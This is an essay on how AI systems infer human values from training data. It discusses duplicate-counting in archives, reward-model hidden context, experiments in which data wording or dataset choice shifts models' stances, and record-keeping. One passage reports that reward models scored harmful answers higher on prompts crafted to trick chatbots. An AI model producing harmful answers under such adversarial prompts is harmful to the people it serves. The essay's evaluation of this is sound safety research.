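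In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) go further and infer values from the results of behaviour that the learner never observed. In one simulated room, Alice has been walking around a fragile vase. A robot then arrives with instructions to reach a purple door, but none about the vase. Since the vase is intact, and many ways of crossing the room would have broken it, the algorithm infers that Alice cares about it, and the robot walks around it. In another room, the robot finds two apples in a basket and infers that it should pick more.

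An archive is also a state of the world left by people, so the same reasoning supports inferring values from it. But the algorithm needs a correct model of how the world changes by itself. In a room with a toy train, it assigns no value to the train's exact position, because its model predicts that the train will move along its track without Alice's help. On the same tests, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) compared a later version of the algorithm with a simpler method that values whatever features the observed state has. In a room where Alice had used a battery to keep the train running, the simpler method wrongly inferred that batteries should not be used up. A learner that counts every copy makes the same kind of mistake, because it treats everything in the archive as something people wanted there.

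### Two curators and a faulty crawler

Two curators, Ines and Omar, have the same values and choose the same five web pages, three that favour candour and two that favour tact. Ines's crawler saves each page once. Omar's faulty crawler saves one of the candour pages six times. A third curator, Ruth, starts with the same pages but deliberately makes five extra copies of that page because she thinks it expresses the point best.

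| Curator | What happened | Estimate if copies count | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Crawler saved each page once | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Omar | Crawler saved one page six times | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Ruth | Copied one page five times on purpose | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Counting copies gives Ines and Omar different values, although they differ only in their equipment. Ignoring copies treats them correctly but misses Ruth's emphasis. No rule based only on the files can do better, because Omar's archive and Ruth's are identical. A learner that assigned a 30% chance to deliberate copying could choose an intermediate value of about 0.63, which would be wrong for both Omar and Ruth.

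Omar left the extra copies in place, as Alice left the vase intact. On the evidence reading, this could show that he didn't mind them, but only if he had looked at the file. If he never opened it, his inaction is uninformative. Shah and colleagues tested the equivalent case with Alice, in a room where the vase stood far from any route she would have taken. When told where she had started, the algorithm correctly treated the intact vase as almost no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal.

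The time someone spends on a task also affects what their actions suggest about their values. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been at work for much longer than she had, it inferred from the two apples she had picked that she didn't care much about them. Similarly, Ruth's five copies suggest enthusiasm if she spent ten minutes on the archive, but less if she spent a year.

Both readings are therefore right about some archives, and which one applies depends on how the archive was made. For Omar, a log of the crawler's errors would easily establish this. Ruth's case is harder because the log would show that she made the copies, but she might have been tired or misjudged how many she had already made.

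### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty with Ruth is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. The observed behaviour is p(R). A learner that knows the behaviour perfectly still has to work out which part comes from R and which from p.

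Ruth's behaviour alone can't reveal her values, R, because for any R there is some way of turning values into actions, p, that produces the same behaviour. She may value candour and act on her values. She may value nothing and copy pages out of habit. Or she may value tact and reliably do the opposite of what would serve it. All three descriptions predict the same archive and everything else she will ever do, so watching her for longer wouldn't distinguish them.

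Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this doesn't help. The shortest descriptions include absurd ones, such as a person who values doing exactly what she does. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so "values candour and pursues it" is about as simple as "values tact and works against it". They also argue that the descriptions people would find reasonable are longer, because these have to specify every human bias in detail. This last claim is a conjecture, and all the results depend on choosing a programming language that isn't rigged to favour a particular answer.

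Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer one another's values all the time and often agree. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and they say observation alone can't supply these. A value learner would need similar assumptions built in. One could be that copying a page on purpose usually indicates approval. That assumption is sensible, but somebody has to choose it, and a learner can't check it against the archive.

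I think the result matters less for most handling choices than it first appears, because people can find out that a crawler was faulty, for example, without a theory of human rationality.

### What reward models do with unrecorded context

Developers routinely meet the same problem in reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. When developers pool everyone's ratings and drop these details, handling choices become hidden context.

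Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that cover every pair equally often.

A ranking by average win rate is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A ranks first. Now suppose we add answer C, which is B with a typo. Everyone prefers B to C, and raters who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B now ranks first even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

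Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If raters who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises only to 50%, so A ranks first again.

Even without duplicates, comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grants, and the other 20% gain 20 units. On average, users gain 3.2 units, but 80% of the ratings go against the information, so the reward model gives lower scores to answers that include it. If the low-income students gained only two units, users would lose 0.4 units on average, and the ratings would be the same.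 No method that uses only these comparisons could distinguish the two cases.

Hidden context can be harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. But a developer who recruits raters mainly from one group can introduce context that favours particular answers, even without changing any labels.

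### How small differences in data change expressed values

Several recent experiments suggest that small differences in data affect what models learn, so these arguments may matter in practice. However, all of the experiments changed the data on purpose.

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested whether the wording of training text affects a model's stance on animal welfare. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features, such as whether a claim was certain or tentative. The passages in a pair shared a topic but differed in that feature. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one side of the pairs and another copy on the other side. Then, on 50 questions, they measured how much more probability each copy assigned to a pro-welfare answer than to an alternative with nearly the same vocabulary.

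Nine of the ten features made a measurable difference. Training on confident claims instead of tentative ones raised the relative probability of the pro-welfare answer by about 21% per token. Moral vocabulary and emotional words had almost as large an effect. Hedged language and concrete sensory detail weakened the pro-welfare stance, and writing in the first person made no clear difference. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, nine of the ten effects were in the same direction, but only six were statistically clear, and several were much smaller.

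The original models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and most of the Llama fine-tunes ended up below that starting point. Confident claims, for example, weakened the stance less than tentative ones did. Some pairs of passages differed in more than style, such as one in which the first passage described an animal bleeding from deep cuts and the second described it resting calmly. The five repetitions of each run used the same 100 passages, so they don't show how well the results would hold for other texts. Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that a filter favouring neutral, encyclopaedic prose could shift a model's stance without removing any subject, though nobody has tested that directly.

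The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 118 of the edited passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then used MAGIC to estimate each passage's influence. In all five runs, the ten passages with the most influence on questions about animal welfare were all volunteers' edits. On other questions about the same organisations, the edits did no better than chance.

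That shows the influence was specific to the topic, but not that the volunteers' choice of words mattered, because the comparison passages weren't about animal welfare. The edits also made up half the training data, when in a real corpus they would be a tiny fraction. And the study measured how well the model predicted text, which Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge is different from what a chatbot tells people. Brazilek and Dunn later found that some apparent effects on this kind of measure nearly vanished once they matched the vocabulary of the passages. The study is still relevant to curators, because many of them give Wikipedia extra weight for its quality and, probably without intending to, also give extra weight to its most active volunteers.

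The clearest case of unplanned influence on the values models express comes from fine-tuning data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one of two popular instruction-following datasets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) or Alpaca (synthetic tasks). They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

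Training on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by one point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data: 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its answers, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who chooses between these collections to improve instruction-following is therefore also choosing the model's stance on immigration.

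Later training on preference data usually changed these stances less. In two standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so they provided little training signal for changing stances. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they built preference data in which the two answers took opposite sides, some methods changed the models' stances substantially.

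Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of examples siding with one group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On rephrased versions of the questions, the models leaned further towards the larger side than their training data did. This happened with all three models and all five training recipes, though the recipe made a considerable difference. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction but by less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

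If the same holds for candour and tact, a model trained on an archive that is 80% candour because of a faulty crawler might side with candour more than 80% of the time. Finding the fault later might not be enough to correct the model. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data returned every model to roughly equal agreement with the two groups, but training on balanced preference pairs changed the models little. To rebalance strongly one-sided models, the preference data had to lean clearly the other way.

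The leanings also passed to other models. Liu and colleagues had one-sided Llama models answer ordinary test questions in mathematics, common sense and academic subjects, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teacher's leaning in every combination tested, including when they came from the Qwen and OLMo families. In earlier work, subliminal transfer between model families was usually slight, so this result deserves replication.

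### Keeping records

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and describes how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it. For the candour archive, the line "one page saved six times because of a crawler fault" would be enough to let the learner use 0.57 instead of a guess. A general description such as "we removed duplicates" would not help, because it leaves out what happened to particular documents. A useful record would give the number of copies found and kept, the reason for each rejection, and who or what made each label.

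Current record-keeping falls well short of this, as Islam and Zaman's audit of model releases showed. Better record-keeping would fix part of the problem with little effort, but people can record only what they notice. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone realising, in which case the difference goes unrecorded. Detailed records of raters' identities and working hours also raise privacy concerns.

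Interpreting a record of what happened also requires assumptions. Ruth's log would show five deliberate copies, but whether to count them as five votes, one vote or a lapse of judgment depends on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't get from observation.

### Modelling the raters

If developers have enough choices from each rater, they can give each rater separate parameters in the reward model, so that the model does not apply one person's taste for long answers to everyone. When the raters' identities are missing, distributional preference learning is a partial substitute. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the choices.

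Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's crowdworker data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The method had no information about the two sets of instructions. It estimated that the visible text explained 53% of the variation in scores in the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% in the separate parts. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that ranked answers by the low end of their estimated score range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. These results are for reward models, not for chatbots trained with them.

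The method detects that people disagree, but not who disagrees or why. Even with a perfect model of every rater, someone would still have to separate each person's values from their habits and mistakes, and decide how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. In the Pell Grant example, knowing exactly what every student wants doesn't determine whether a large benefit to a few should outweigh a small annoyance to many.

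### Writing the values down

If developers state the values they want, a model has to infer less from its training data. A company could instruct its model to be candid about facts and tactful about people, and the number of copies of a text in an archive would then matter less. The public could also criticize the company's choice, which it can't do with an accident of crawling.

But a written instruction needs interpreting too. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves has obeyed, but anyone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. They treat instructions, and even reward functions that experts write by hand, as evidence of what people want. Experts write a reward function with certain situations in mind, and it may fail in others.

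A language model also learns the meanings of words such as "candid" and "tactful" largely from its training data. If a filter has removed most of the writing from communities that consider bluntness polite, a model told to be tactful may follow the instruction faithfully but apply only one community's idea of tact.
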